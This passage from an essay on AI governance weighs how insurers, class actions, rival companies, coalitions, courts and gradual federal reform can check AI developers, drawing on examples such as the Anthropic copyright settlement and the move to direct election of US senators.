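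Insurers can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. An exclusion gives companies a reason to be careful, but it may leave victims without compensation. Insurance works poorly for catastrophes. A developer worth $100 billion would already be bankrupt after losing that much, so it has no financial reason to insure against the rest of a $1 trillion loss.

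Courts can make up for a lack of organization through class actions, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position and the lawyers take their fee from the winnings. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Few authors could have afforded to sue alone. But copyright law sets damages for each work, whereas someone exposed to a small risk of catastrophe has no comparable claim until the harm occurs.

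Rival companies have expertise that most critics lack. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published what they found. Rivals may be less willing to expose a weakness they share, or to object to a rule that burdens only newcomers.

Ibison's workshop found that nearly all these groups face the same two limits. Companies keep too much secret, and the groups have far less money than the companies do. A law that forces disclosure would therefore help many groups at once.

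### Which conditions can replace one another?

When actors benefit from cheating and cheating is hard to detect, both information and enforcement are necessary. In an assurance game, where each actor prefers to cooperate if the others do, information alone may be enough. Voters who ban a data center don't need testers or whistleblowers, because anyone can see whether a company builds it.

Any rule about what models can do requires technical capacity, but not all of it has to be in government. Private auditors can replace many public testers as long as the state employs enough experts to check the auditors. But more staff can't replace legal access, as Britain learned during those 17 days.

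A broad coalition and a split in the industry can partly substitute for each other. If DuPont had not changed sides, a larger public campaign might have been needed. Opponents of data centers won local votes even though the industry was largely united against them.

Protection from regulatory capture is helpful but not essential at first, because a weakly captured regulator can still do some good. It becomes more important as companies learn whom to hire and what to ask for. Durability is essential for pacing AI development, since a developer that slows down may give up a lead it can't recover. Much less would be lost if a rule on labeling AI-generated videos lapsed for a year and was then restored.

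### Can captured institutions reform themselves?

Reforms that would reduce concentrated power must get through legislatures, agencies and courts that powerful actors already influence, and the influence that makes reform necessary may also be strong enough to block it.

The objection isn't decisive, because the powerful are rarely both united and in control of every route to reform. Anthropic supported SB 53 while industry groups fought it, and Republican governors helped defeat their own party's plan to override state AI laws. Courts can rule against an administration, though they disagreed with each other in the two rulings on Anthropic's blacklisting. Voters can also replace officials, as they did in November 2026, though the new officials will also need donors.

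The move to direct election of US senators shows how federalism and gradual reform can work together. State legislatures used to choose senators, and for years the Senate blocked proposals to let voters do it, so reformers turned to the states. In Oregon, candidates for the state legislature began pledging to elect whichever Senate candidate won the popular vote. By 1912 as many as 29 states had given voters some say, so many senators already owed their seats to the public and had less reason to resist. In 1913 the states ratified the Seventeenth Amendment, which required direct election.

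Small AI reforms could build support for larger ones. Mandatory incident reports might reveal problems that persuade voters to demand testing, and a testing agency would develop experts who could argue for stronger powers. But a weak law can let legislators claim they have dealt with the issue, especially if it overrides stronger state laws.

Opponents of a durable reform also have to block it every time it comes up, because it has to pass only once. If an industry had a 90% chance of blocking a bill in each two-year Congress, it would have only a 59% chance of blocking it for ten years. This is encouraging for most causes but less so for AI, because companies and governments may need people's work and consent much less by the time the bill passes.
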